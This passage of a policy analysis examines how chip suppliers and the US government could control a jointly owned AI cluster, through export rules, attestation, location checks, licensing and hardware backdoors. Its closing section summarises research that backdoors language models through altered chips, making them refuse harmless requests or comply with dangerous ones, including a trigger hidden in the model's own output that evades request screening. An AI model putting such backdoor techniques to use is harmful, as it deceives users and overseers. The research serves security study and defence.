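The response also took six years, from the decision to build Ariane to its first flight, even though Europe already had a launch site in French Guiana and experience from the earlier Europa rocket. If a cluster were cut off from new chips while its rivals grew at the current rate, its size relative to theirs would halve in about eight months, so its owners would need to have started on their alternative long before the dispute.

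### Software, spares and the F-35

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that the United States developed with eight partner countries. Britain was the only partner at the programme's highest level, and its arms company BAE Systems was the largest subcontractor. Britain wanted "operational sovereignty", the ability to operate and maintain its aircraft without needing American permission. To get this, it sought access to the aircraft's source code, the form of the software that programmers can read and change.

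The partners were due to sign an agreement on producing and supporting the aircraft by the end of 2006, and Britain used its signature as leverage. FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum* reported that British and Australian officials told Congress in March that they would not sign without the technology they needed. FlightGlobal also reported that Britain had already spent £560 million on the programme. A committee of British MPs urged the government to prepare an alternative aircraft if the guarantees did not arrive that year. The dispute reached the president and the prime minister, and Britain signed on 12 December. According to *Lord Drayson signs joint strike fighter deal* (2006), Lord Drayson, the minister responsible, said that he had received the necessary assurances that day.

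Three years later, the United States announced that no partner would get the source code. *US Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements* (Moore, Young, Ito et al., 2010) described how an American-led facility would instead develop the software, build in any changes and send new versions to everyone who flew the aircraft. The paper warned that other countries would wonder what to expect if the United States treated its closest ally this way. The British defence ministry did not protest in public, and said it had the data it needed at that stage and was confident of getting the rest.

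TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* quotes the aviation writer Bill Sweetman, who thought the United States refused to share the source code in 2009 because it judged that its partners were committed by then. This fits the hold-up problem well, since Britain could threaten to leave far more convincingly before it signed. But this is one observer's reading of American motives, and Britain may have received enough data in other ways to make the source code less important.

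Accelerator owners are already in the position Britain tried to avoid, because they receive firmware they cannot change. If they want to be able to change it, they should agree on terms before they buy that state exactly what the supplier will hand over. Drayson's assurances evidently left room for the United States to withhold the source code.

The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019, with the support of other partners, after Turkey bought Russian S-400 air defence missiles. Turkey had been a partner in the programme, and its companies had made parts for the F-35 for years. TWZ reported that Turkey could not take delivery of aircraft and parts it had already paid for, and that its companies lost their place in the supply chain. Turkey went on to develop its own stealth fighter, Kaan, which first flew in 2024. In March 2025, it was still negotiating to return to the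 F-35 programme.

The Turkish case shows that a partner can lose its rights because of a dispute outside the joint project. Making components did not protect Turkey, because the other partners could find new suppliers more easily than Turkey could find another stealth fighter. But other partners, who shared the American concern about the Russian missiles, also supported Turkey's removal. The case is weaker evidence of what would happen if the United States tried to expel a partner over an issue where the others disagreed with it.

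In early 2025, many Europeans began to worry that the United States could disable F-35s remotely. President Trump had just cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, and newspapers in several countries discussed a possible kill switch. The American office that runs the programme replied, "There is no kill switch", as Fortune's *Trump's trade war could claim a new victim* (2025) reported. Belgian and Swiss officials also rejected the idea, and nobody has produced evidence of one. (Suppliers have hidden functions in other equipment, which a later section describes.)

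TWZ argued that the United States would not need a kill switch because it could stop supporting the aircraft. Foreign air forces must send many sealed electronic parts to designated facilities for repair, and they plan missions and order spares through an American-controlled computer network. They also depend on facilities in the United States for data files about enemy air defences, which help the aircraft avoid them. Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and eight other countries pay the whole cost of the unit that helps them prepare these files, but American policy forbids them to run their own tests outside the continental United States.

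An aircraft cut off from this support could still fly for a while with the spares on hand, but it would be easier to detect and shoot down. An AI cluster would probably be less affected at first, because it needs no regular intelligence from the supplier and its existing firmware would keep working. But it could fall behind faster, because a frontier AI project's rivals might more than double their computing power in a year, while the enemy aircraft that an F-35 might face improve slowly.

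Only Israel has negotiated its way out of most of this dependence. It can operate its F-35s outside the American network, install its own software and carry out major maintenance itself, though it still needs spare parts from abroad. The United States gave Israel what it had refused to others, so the terms depend partly on bargaining.

Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that Britain would need a decade and a vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35. He also thought people worried too much about this one aircraft. Many European air forces also depend on the United States for satellite communications, targeting and munitions, so they would struggle even with a fighter of their own. Similarly, owners who replaced a cluster's American accelerators would remain dependent on the United States if they still needed American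 design software or networking equipment.

### Pressure that leaves no record

These cases cannot show how often suppliers use their power over partners. Historians and journalists notice disputes, and a threat that works quickly may never lead to one. Johnson asked the Europeans to keep his 1971 letter on launches confidential. If they had accepted the terms and dropped their plans for a rocket, few people would have heard about the letter.

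A partner may also change how it describes a project before anyone threatens to withhold technology. The CIA reported that France and West Germany first described Symphonie as purely experimental to qualify for American help, although French officials privately hoped to put it into regular service. In the same memorandum, the agency also reported that the two countries failed to buy several important satellite parts from American manufacturers in the spring of 1970, but it did not explain why. The US government may have refused a licence, or the manufacturers may have asked too high a price.

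Restraint by suppliers is even harder to see, because uninterrupted deliveries attract little attention. The United States, for example, has kept supplying parts, software and data to most F-35 operators through many disagreements over trade and foreign policy. A count of known disputes would therefore miss both successful private threats and the many times a supplier had leverage and did not use it. These omissions bias the count in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which bias is larger.

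The United States is also the supplier in every case here. Its record is the most relevant one for accelerators, but it is weak evidence of how Taiwan would behave. Taiwan relies on other countries for its security in a way the United States does not, so it would have more to lose by angering a cluster's owners.

### Export rules that rank America's partners

American export rules for AI chips have already treated some friendly countries less favorably than others. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three groups. Goldman (2025) reported in *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips* that 18 close allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy without limits. China, Russia and other countries already under restrictions remained so. All other countries faced a cap on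 chip imports, which they could raise through an agreement with the US government. This last group included Poland, a NATO member, as well as Israel, Switzerland and Mexico.

The Polish government asked why it was in the lower group and never got a clear answer, according to *Securing AI Chips in the Global Race to Build AI Hubs*, an opinion article in Brussels Report. If Germany and Poland had owned a cluster together, the rule would have let Germany buy freely but limited Poland. Germany could then have bought the chips for both and kept them on its own territory, but having physical possession would have changed the balance between the owners.

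The caps never took practical effect. Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explained. That month, after industry and allied governments protested, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The European Commission welcomed the decision. That summer, in a trade agreement with the United States, the EU promised to buy $40 billion of American AI chips, although Brussels Report noted that the agreement neither bound the EU to provide the money nor guaranteed the supply.

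Europe had responded to American launch conditions by building a rocket, but its promise to buy more American chips would deepen its dependence. The promise may still have been sensible, since Europe needed accelerators immediately and had no equivalent of its own.

The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, which left exporters unsure whether parts of it still applied. The Commerce Department formally rescinded most of it in a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main changes. The American government had introduced one system for its partners, abandoned it and brought in parts of another in 22 months, less time than many governments take to approve and build a data centre.

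The new rule mainly aims to stop Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced accelerators from renting them in data centres outside China, as they have been able to do. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, described it as bringing remote access into line with the existing limits on physical shipments. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced accelerators to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these countries.

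"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a score based on a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, or less than 1% of a cluster of 100,000. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so the owners of a cluster spread across several countries might not be able to stay under the threshold by dividing the customers among its sites.

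The rule also applies after the chips are delivered. If an owner starts to serve Chinese companies above the threshold a year after installing its accelerators, it may need an American licence, even if it bought the chips from someone else. Data centres that were already providing such services when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This is almost exactly hold-up, because an owner that needs more chips must accept conditions on the ones it already has.

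This export rule would affect a joint project that included China, as Forethought's plan might one day. If China joined and Chinese companies used the project's computers in the Netherlands, the United States could demand a licence even if every member had voted to give those companies access. Under Forethought's plan, the United States could also block China's admission with its 52% of the votes. The export rule would give it similar power in a project where it had no votes.

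Most allies can avoid this condition by not serving Chinese companies. The rule is stricter for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Exporters now generally need a licence to send advanced accelerators to these countries, even if no Chinese company will use them. The Commerce Department says this is because chips sent there could end up in China. Thailand is a treaty ally of the United States, and Singapore has long been a close military partner.

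Qualifying companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in all five countries if the exporter reports the transactions. An American cloud company could therefore equip a data centre in Singapore without a licence, while the government of Singapore would need one for the same chips. The US government may well grant it, and a licence requirement is much milder than a ban. But a jointly owned cluster would have to wait for the US government's decision, while its American competitors would not.

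Nvidia has begun to help enforce the rule. On 30 November 2026, it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its data-centre accelerators must use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where the chips are, as TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reported. Until then, the software had been largely optional. The requirement might not apply to a cluster whose owners used it only for their own work, but it probably would if they sold spare capacity.

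## What controls do AI chips already contain, and who holds the keys?

Nvidia is making its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States. The software builds on security functions already in Nvidia's accelerators. Designers added most of these to protect customers from thieves, saboteurs and dishonest data-centre staff. But each function depends on a secret, and in a jointly owned cluster an American company would usually hold it.

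### Starting the chip

When an accelerator powers on, it first runs a small program that is built into the silicon and that nobody can change after manufacture. This program reads the next piece of firmware, computes a short fingerprint of it and checks that the designer signed that fingerprint. If the signature is valid, the new piece runs and checks the next one the same way, until the whole chip is working. Engineers call this chain of checks secure boot.

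Secure boot runs entirely on the chip, without contacting Nvidia or needing a network connection, and the signatures normally have no expiry date. An accelerator with working firmware will therefore still start next year, even if Nvidia and the US government both object.

The signing key gives its holder power over the next version of the firmware. Nvidia could refuse to sign a fix, or sign a version containing something the owners don't want, such as a speed limit. The owners' staff decide whether to install a new version, but they may feel they have little choice if hackers are already exploiting a security flaw in the old one.

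Owners may be unable to reverse a firmware update. Old firmware still has a valid signature, so an attacker could reinstall a version with a known security flaw. To prevent this, designers build tiny fuses into many chips. An update can burn a fuse, after which the chip rejects all earlier versions. Owners can partly protect themselves by trying each update on a few machines first, but this test would miss a limit that took effect only months later.

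Nvidia has limited its own products in a similar way. In February 2021 it released a gaming card, the GeForce RTX 3060, that ran at about half speed when it detected the calculations used to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Nvidia announced the limit, which it added because miners were buying cards that it wanted gamers to have. The driver, the firmware and the chip checked one another, so owners could not remove the limit by replacing only one of them. Within a month, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. By May 2022 a mining company had published software that defeated it on later cards as well.

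A designer can make a chip recognise one kind of work and slow it down, but may struggle to keep that limit in place when many owners want to remove it. Nvidia would probably protect an expensive accelerator better than a gaming card, but a government relying on such a limit would still have to worry that a co-owner's engineers would eventually bypass it.

### Proving what a chip is

Attestation, in which a chip signs a report on itself, involves Nvidia at nearly every stage. According to Nvidia, Fleet Intelligence uses a program on the server to request measurements of the accelerator's firmware and settings. The accelerator signs them, using certificates that trace back to Nvidia, and the program sends them to Nvidia's attestation service. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia produces when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily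 or whenever the operator requests it.

A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public number belongs to a genuine chip. Nvidia can revoke it, for example if a thief has extracted the chip's secret number. Anyone checking the chip can ask Nvidia's servers whether the certificate is still valid. Each accelerator has its own certificate, so Nvidia could revoke the certificates of one member's chips without affecting the other members' chips.

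An accelerator whose certificate has been revoked can still run a model, but others can no longer verify that the chip is genuine. If the cluster's software sends work only to chips that pass attestation, revoking all the certificates would stop the cluster almost as effectively as a power cut, but if the software never checks attestation, the owners might not notice the revocation.

Members that distrust each other have good reason to ask for attestation, but the more they rely on it to check one another, the more power they give Nvidia, which can revoke it. For example, Germany might store a valuable model in the Dutch data centre and release the decryption key only to accelerators that pass attestation. That would protect Germany against Dutch staff who substituted a doctored machine, but it would also let Nvidia lock Germany out of its own model.

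They can limit that power by running the checking software themselves, with saved copies of the certificates and reference values. For example, they could agree to accept a chip for six months after its last successful check with Nvidia. But for up to six months, they might also trust a chip whose secret had been stolen.

### Keeping data secret from the operator

Whoever runs a server can normally read the data on it. Confidential computing, which Nvidia first offered on its H100 accelerator, is meant to prevent this. The server's processor creates a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and encrypts its memory so that the data centre's staff can't read it. The accelerator starts in a mode that blocks outside access to its memory. The virtual machine then requests an attestation report from the accelerator. If the report is satisfactory, the two establish a shared secret key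 and encrypt the data that passes between them. The accelerator accepts work only after software in the virtual machine has marked it as ready.

With this technology, Canada could run a secret model in the Dutch data centre without showing it to the Dutch. But Canada would have to trust Nvidia, an American company, and the designer of the server's main processor, usually AMD or Intel, which are also American.

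If Nvidia signed firmware that secretly copied Canada's data, the firmware's fingerprint would differ from the old version's. But Nvidia also issues the list of approved fingerprints, so the check would still pass. Canada could avoid this by accepting only fingerprints it had approved itself, although it still wouldn't know whether the approved version contained a backdoor.

There is no evidence that Nvidia has ever done this. The risk is that the United States would gain its co-owners' secrets while the cluster kept running normally, which is different from what usually worries chip buyers.

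### Finding a chip by timing its replies

The same signatures can help to show where a chip is. A server at a known location sends the accelerator a random number. The accelerator signs it and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. The signature proves which chip answered, and the random number stops anyone from preparing the answer in advance. Since nothing travels faster than light, the chip can be no farther from the server than

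d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, and t is the time for the round trip. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, so if the signal travelled by fibre the limit is 1,000 km. Cables rarely run straight and computing the signature takes time, so the chip is usually closer still.

If someone smuggles an accelerator from Rotterdam to Shanghai and leaves a relay in Rotterdam to pass messages on, the relay can answer the server quickly but can't produce the chip's signature. It has to send the random number about 9,000 km to Shanghai and wait for the reply, which takes at least 60 milliseconds even at the speed of light. The smuggler would do better to extract the chip's secret number and leave a copy on an ordinary computer in Rotterdam, so the method works only if the secret number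 can't be extracted from the chip.

Timing is good for ruling out distant places, but much worse for telling neighbouring countries apart. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the possible radius in fibre, and a busy network can easily add a millisecond. A quick reply to a server in Frankfurt would show that a chip was not in China, but might not show whether it was in the Netherlands or Germany. Using several servers in different cities can narrow the area. A slow reply proves very little, because a chip in its declared location can also reply slowly over a bad connection.

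The members of a joint cluster would presumably tell the United States where their data centres were, so a location check would reveal little. It could show that they had moved machines a long way, for example out of the American half of the project during a quarrel. It would give serious leverage only if the chips had to pass it to keep working. Whoever ran the timing servers could then disable chips that were exactly where their owners said they were, by refusing to contact them or by shrinking the permitted area.

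### Fleet Intelligence, from optional to required

Nvidia presented Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a maintenance tool. Customers who opted in would install the software themselves, and it would show them their accelerators' temperature and power use and which parts were about to fail. Nvidia said the software could read data from the accelerators but not change their settings or operation. In the same announcement, it denied that its GPUs contained tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors, as it had after China accused it of building such functions into a chip made for the Chinese market.

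The tool can also estimate an accelerator's location from the communication delay between the accelerator and Nvidia's servers, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, which cites a Reuters report. The estimate is about as accurate as one based on a computer's internet address, which is usually good enough to identify the country.

When Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it would make the tool compulsory for non-US cloud companies, it described the purpose differently, saying the companies would use it to verify the identity and location of their Nvidia products for audits by BIS, the export control bureau. The tool covered just over 100,000 accelerators at the time, about half as many as were in the cluster xAI used to train Grok 4. Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites to check that the products were still where they were allowed to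 be.

The tool went from optional to required in less than a year, without an act of Congress. Commercial pressure may spread it further. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin, the head of sales at an Illinois company with its Asian hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin called the new American export rules "another hurdle" for honest customers who had already passed background checks. He said his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so would help get its chips approved. The joint owners of a cluster waiting for an export licence might make the same choice.

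Usage data are probably more sensitive for the owners than location. Fleet Intelligence sends Nvidia data on the accelerators' utilization, power draw, connection performance and errors. If thousands of accelerators ran near full capacity for weeks, Nvidia could infer that a large training run was under way. It could also see when failures had begun to slow the run, which would be a good time for a supplier to make demands.

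Nvidia does not have to share these data with the US government unless the law requires it, but the two are building closer ties. The company has created a national security team under a new vice president for global intelligence. The team's members have worked in government, and part of their job is to deal with the intelligence community.

Nvidia has published the source code of the program that collects the data, so owners can see what it sends and store a sample on their own machines. The program runs on the server, not inside the accelerator, so owners can also remove it without stopping the accelerator. Owners of an older cluster would reveal somewhat less, because the attestation check works on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper, the generation used in JUPITER.

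### The Chip Security Act

A bill in the US Congress would make location checks a legal requirement. Eight members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking accelerators to China, as Reuters reported in *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). A draft from that July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), also included a statement that American technology should be the foundation of the world's AI. Under these two aims, other countries would build on American chips and have to keep proving where those chips are.

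The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department choose how to detect illegally diverted chips. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists inspections of data centres, written statements by companies, and "pings", in which the accelerator signals its location. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text. Within a year of enactment, the department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, as far as is practicable with techniques feasible at enactment.

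Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, thinks the bill is too weak. It calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice, so a data centre could move incriminating items off-site before the inspectors arrived. Its deadlines are also longer than those in the 2025 version. A co-owner might instead find the bill too broad. It covers re-exports, so members that moved accelerators from a Dutch site to a German one might have to add an approved mechanism, even if the chips first arrived without one.

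The main dispute is about whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor and former physicist who has designed chips, had told Reuters in 2025 that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. In November 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." He had nothing in writing, and Newsroom America noted that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

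Foster has the better case on basic feasibility. Timing a signed reply is simple, and less than three weeks after his interview Nvidia announced that it would rely on a tool that locates chips. The association has a stronger point about testing, because Nvidia has used the tool on 100,000 accelerators whose owners volunteered, and smugglers will try much harder to fool it. Both sides also have interests at stake. Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China* quotes an NBC News report that six companies backed the bill in a joint letter. These companies specialise in tracking sensitive shipments, so they might well gain business from the bill.

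*The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety's rebuttal of common objections to the bill, denies that the bill would give the United States a kill switch and asserts that it explicitly forbids kill switches and backdoors. But the clause it quotes provides only that nobody may read the Act as requiring them. That is weaker than a ban, because it would not stop Nvidia from adding a kill switch voluntarily or Congress from requiring one in a later law. Co-owners who wanted a firm assurance would need a clause prohibiting such functions in the chips they bought.

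The bill is most likely to pass as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress nearly always approves. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add three measures on chip exports to the act, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

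The measures were still pending that day. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI. He put the chance of at least a couple passing as high as 65%. Congress is due to settle the final text of the defence bill in December. If the bill includes the Chip Security Act with the one-year deadline unchanged, the Commerce Department will have until about the end of 2027 to impose the act's requirements.

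### Licences that run out

Foster originally wanted to do more than track chips. In 2025 he told Reuters that he also planned rules to stop chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls. One way to do this is offline licensing, in which a chip loses some or all of its function unless its owner keeps renewing its licence.

The chip stores an allowance of days or calculations in protected memory. Before the allowance runs out, the chip generates a random number, which the owner sends to the licensor with the chip's identity. The licensor returns a short signed file that contains both and grants a new allowance. The random number prevents anyone from using the same file twice. The owner loads the file, and the chip checks the signature and continues running. Without a new file, it slows down or stops. The method is "offline" because the chip needs no network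 connection, and the owner could bring the file to the data centre on a memory stick.

Suppose the licences last 90 days and an equal share of them comes up for renewal each day. If the licensor stopped renewing them, a third of the cluster would shut down within 30 days and all of it within 90. By comparison, hardware failures at 9% a year would remove less than 1% of the chips in the first 30 days. A stockpile of spare chips would not help, because the spares would need licences too.

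Nvidia is not known to have built such a licence into its data-centre accelerators, and its denial of kill switches appears to rule one out. Its closest product is software that shares an accelerator among several virtual machines and slows down if it can't obtain a licence. A cluster's owners could do without that software.

Nvidia might be able to add licensing without replacing the chips. James Petrie, who worked out a design in 2024, argued that a firmware update could deliver a basic version. The chip would need secure boot, protection against reinstalling older firmware, and a little protected memory, and public documents suggested that the H100 had all three. He accepted that an owner with the right equipment could defeat this version by tampering with the chips, although tampering with thousands would be difficult.

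The owners of an existing cluster could refuse the update. They would have less choice about new chips, which could arrive with the licensing firmware already installed. The US government could then make the firmware a condition of an export licence, and the owners would have to accept it or go without the chips.

Licensing could also benefit the buyers. A supplier that can disable chips later has less to fear from selling them, and Petrie suggested that the United States might allow some exports that it would otherwise ban. Licensing would also make stolen accelerators much less useful. With a ten-year licence, the owners would depend on the supplier about as little as they do today, but with a 30-day licence they would need its goodwill every month. It also matters who signs the licences, and a later section considers whether several members could do so together.

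### Cutting the cable

The owners could disconnect the whole cluster from outside networks. The table shows what each control would let the US government do, and how much of that it could still do after a disconnection.

| Control | Status in early December 2026 | Who holds the key | What the US government could do with it | If the cluster is disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot and signed firmware | Exists | Accelerator's designer | Block repairs; with the designer's help, hide a limit in an update | Installed firmware keeps working |
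| Attestation and revocation | Exists | Accelerator's designer | Make chosen chips fail their checks, with the designer's help | Owners can use saved certificates |
| Confidential computing | Exists | Designers of the accelerator and the main processor | Read co-owners' data through altered firmware | Copied data has no easy way out |
| Fleet Intelligence | Exists; Nvidia is making it compulsory for non-US cloud companies | Nvidia | Learn where chips are and perhaps how busy they are | Reports stop |
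| Location checks required by law | Proposed in the Chip Security Act | Commerce Department, which would choose the method | Demand proof of location, and refuse more chips without it | Pings fail, but inspections still work |
| Offline licensing | Proposed | Whoever signs the licences | Slow or stop the chips by refusing to renew | Chips stop when their allowance runs out |

The existing controls therefore give the US government good information and some indirect power, but no publicly known way to switch off a cluster whose owners have disconnected it and stopped installing updates. Offline licensing would provide one, and it is the proposal the other members have most reason to resist, or to accept only on terms they help set.

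Disconnecting the cluster also has drawbacks. Customers could no longer reach it over the internet, and a cluster spread across several countries would need private lines between its sites. Nvidia might also treat the loss of contact as a breach of its conditions and refuse further deliveries. Much of the power of these controls therefore comes from the threat of withholding future chips, because owners who need them will usually answer the questions they are asked.

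### Switching off the machines that make the chips

Remote disabling may already exist one step earlier in the supply chain. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, could remotely disable the ones it had sold to TSMC. Unnamed sources said ASML had reassured Dutch officials in meetings that it could do this if China invaded Taiwan. The machines need frequent maintenance and spare parts from ASML, so an invader would struggle to keep them running even without a remote switch.

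Nobody has publicly demonstrated the switch, and the anonymous accounts don't settle important details, including whether TSMC could block the command by disconnecting the machines. But the report suggests that even a customer as powerful as TSMC will accept some remote control over its most valuable equipment if no other company makes that equipment. The buyers of a few hundred thousand accelerators would have less bargaining power than TSMC.

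The effects on a joint cluster would be slower than those of a switch in the accelerators. Installed chips would keep working, but new ones would stop arriving. The cluster's rivals would lose most of their supply, since they also depend on TSMC. If that stopped their growth altogether, the cluster would fall behind only as fast as its own chips failed.

The switch would do little to protect the other members from Taiwan. If Taiwan refused to export chips, disabling its factories would only prolong the shortage. The Dutch government could use the switch to deny the factories to an invader, or threaten to use it in a dispute with Taiwan, but using it would also cut off its partners' chips.

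## What could a hidden backdoor do, and have suppliers hidden one before?

If ASML's lithography machines have a remote switch, the company reportedly told Dutch officials about it. A hardware backdoor, by contrast, is a function hidden from the machine's owner. Nobody has publicly shown that a data-centre accelerator contains one. But suppliers and intelligence agencies have hidden backdoors in other equipment, and researchers have built experimental ones for AI chips.

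### Ways in

An accelerator passes through many hands before it reaches a data centre, and someone could add a backdoor at almost any stage.

| Stage | Who could add it | Which machines it would affect | Known or alleged case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The chip designer, or a firm that sells it software or ready-made circuits | Every chip of that type | Crypto AG's cipher machines |
| Fabrication | The foundry | Every chip of that type, or chosen batches | None publicly confirmed |
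| Board assembly | The firm that builds the server boards | Chosen batches of servers | Supermicro (disputed) |
| Firmware | Whoever holds the signing key | Any machine that installs it, including a single customer's | Newag's trains |
| Transit | An intelligence agency that can divert the shipment | One buyer's machines | The NSA's interception of network equipment |

A backdoor added during design or fabrication would usually end up in the supplier's own data centres too. Under Forethought's plan, the American half of the project would probably use the same accelerators as the Dutch and Japanese sites. A foreign government that discovered an American backdoor could then use it against the United States. Backdoors added through firmware or by intercepting shipments avoid this problem, because a firmware file can go to one customer and a shipment is addressed to a known buyer, whereas a foundry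 would find it harder to single out one buyer.

Some backdoors work all the time. For example, a designer could weaken the part of a chip that produces random numbers, so that anyone who knew about the weakness could guess the owner's encryption keys. Others stay dormant until something activates them, which makes them harder to find in tests. The trigger could be a date, a place, a pattern in the data or a command sent over a network. Disconnecting the cluster would block a network command but wouldn't stop a backdoor set to activate on a certain date. The US government has no publicly known way to stop a disconnected cluster using the declared functions in today's accelerators, but a hidden timer could stop one.

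Once active, a backdoor could stop the cluster's chips, corrupt their results or leak secrets. Stopping the chips would do the most immediate damage, but the owners would notice at once. Corruption can be much harder to notice. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, describe attackers who want to slow an AI system down, reduce its accuracy or flood its operators with false alarms. All of these could pass for ordinary technical problems.

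Suppose a hidden function made each accelerator crash once every 1,000 days on average. An owner who tested one chip for a month would have a 3% chance of seeing a crash, but a training run on 10,000 chips would have about ten extra crashes a day. Without the backdoor, the same run would have about two and a half crashes a day if ordinary faults occurred at the 9% annual rate reported for Meta's Llama training. The owners would notice the increase, but they might blame a bad batch of chips and ask the supplier for help.

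### Experiments on small devices

In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) split a backdoor between an AI model and the chip that ran it. They worked with image classifiers, models that decide what a picture shows, on chips custom-made for small devices, such as those used in sensors and cars. They changed the model slightly so that it reacted internally to a trigger, such as a small coloured square in the picture, but still gave the right answer. They also altered the chip to detect this reaction and change the answer.

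Neither the altered model nor the altered chip did any harm alone. On a normal chip, the altered model gave the attacker's chosen answer for at most 0.6% of the pictures with the trigger. On the altered chip, the simplest version of the attack succeeded every time across four standard image collections. The model's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most 2.6 percentage points.

The added circuits took up about 0.1% of the chip's area or less, and Amgain and colleagues argued that normal manufacturing variation would hide them. They did not test this with the usual hardware inspection methods, which they considered impractical against such an attack. In one of their designs, the backdoor raised power use by up to 3.4%, which seems harder to hide. The evidence that nobody could find the altered circuits is therefore weaker than the evidence that the attack works.

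In November 2026, Amgain, Paria and colleagues, a team with some of the same members, extended the idea to language models in *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* They tried to make models refuse harmless requests, criticise a chosen subject, or comply with dangerous requests they would normally refuse. The table gives the share of triggered requests on which the attack succeeded, for a normal chip and for an altered one.

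| Model | Aim of the attack | Normal chip | Altered chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Refuse harmless requests | 3.3% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Comply with dangerous requests | 3.1% | 82.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | Refuse harmless requests | 9.4% | 99.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | Comply with dangerous requests | 0% | 82.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | All three aims | 1.3–10.1% | 78.2–96.0% |

In one version, the trigger was a company's name that the model might mention in its own answer, so the user did not have to type it. Because an ordinary request for a recommendation could set off the backdoor, screening users' requests would not have stopped it. In tests, this version worked more than 99% of the time.

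The overhead of the extra hardware again looked tiny, at 0.07% more power. But Amgain and colleagues measured it on a reprogrammable chip running a toy model with about 260,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour. The smallest model in their main attack tests had 1.5 billion, nearly 6,000 times as many. Those tests show that the attack can control larger models, but not how much overhead it would add to an accelerator that runs them.

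Both studies assume that the saboteur can change the model as well as the chip. This is realistic for small devices, where a customer might send its trained model to a hardware firm, which adapts the model to a custom chip and returns the two together.

### An attack on Nvidia hardware

On 29 October 2026, Eclypsium, a company that sells hardware and firmware security products, demonstrated an attack much closer to a data centre. The attack changed a model's weights, the parameters set by training, after the computer had loaded them into memory. 何 (2026) reported in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* that one altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and another advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking medical help at once. Each attack could take less than a minute, and the user would see nothing wrong.

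Owners usually check a model's files before loading them, but an attacker can alter the loaded copy afterward. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) reports that Eclypsium called this an "integrity gap" between the verified files and the version that produces the answers. Checking the firmware's signature when the chip starts would not reveal a later change to the model either.

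Kalaycı (2026) explained in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* that the attacker had to control either the server's management processor or its data-processing unit, a network card with its own processor. Some security settings also had to be off. From the network card, the attacker could read and change data in the server's memory.

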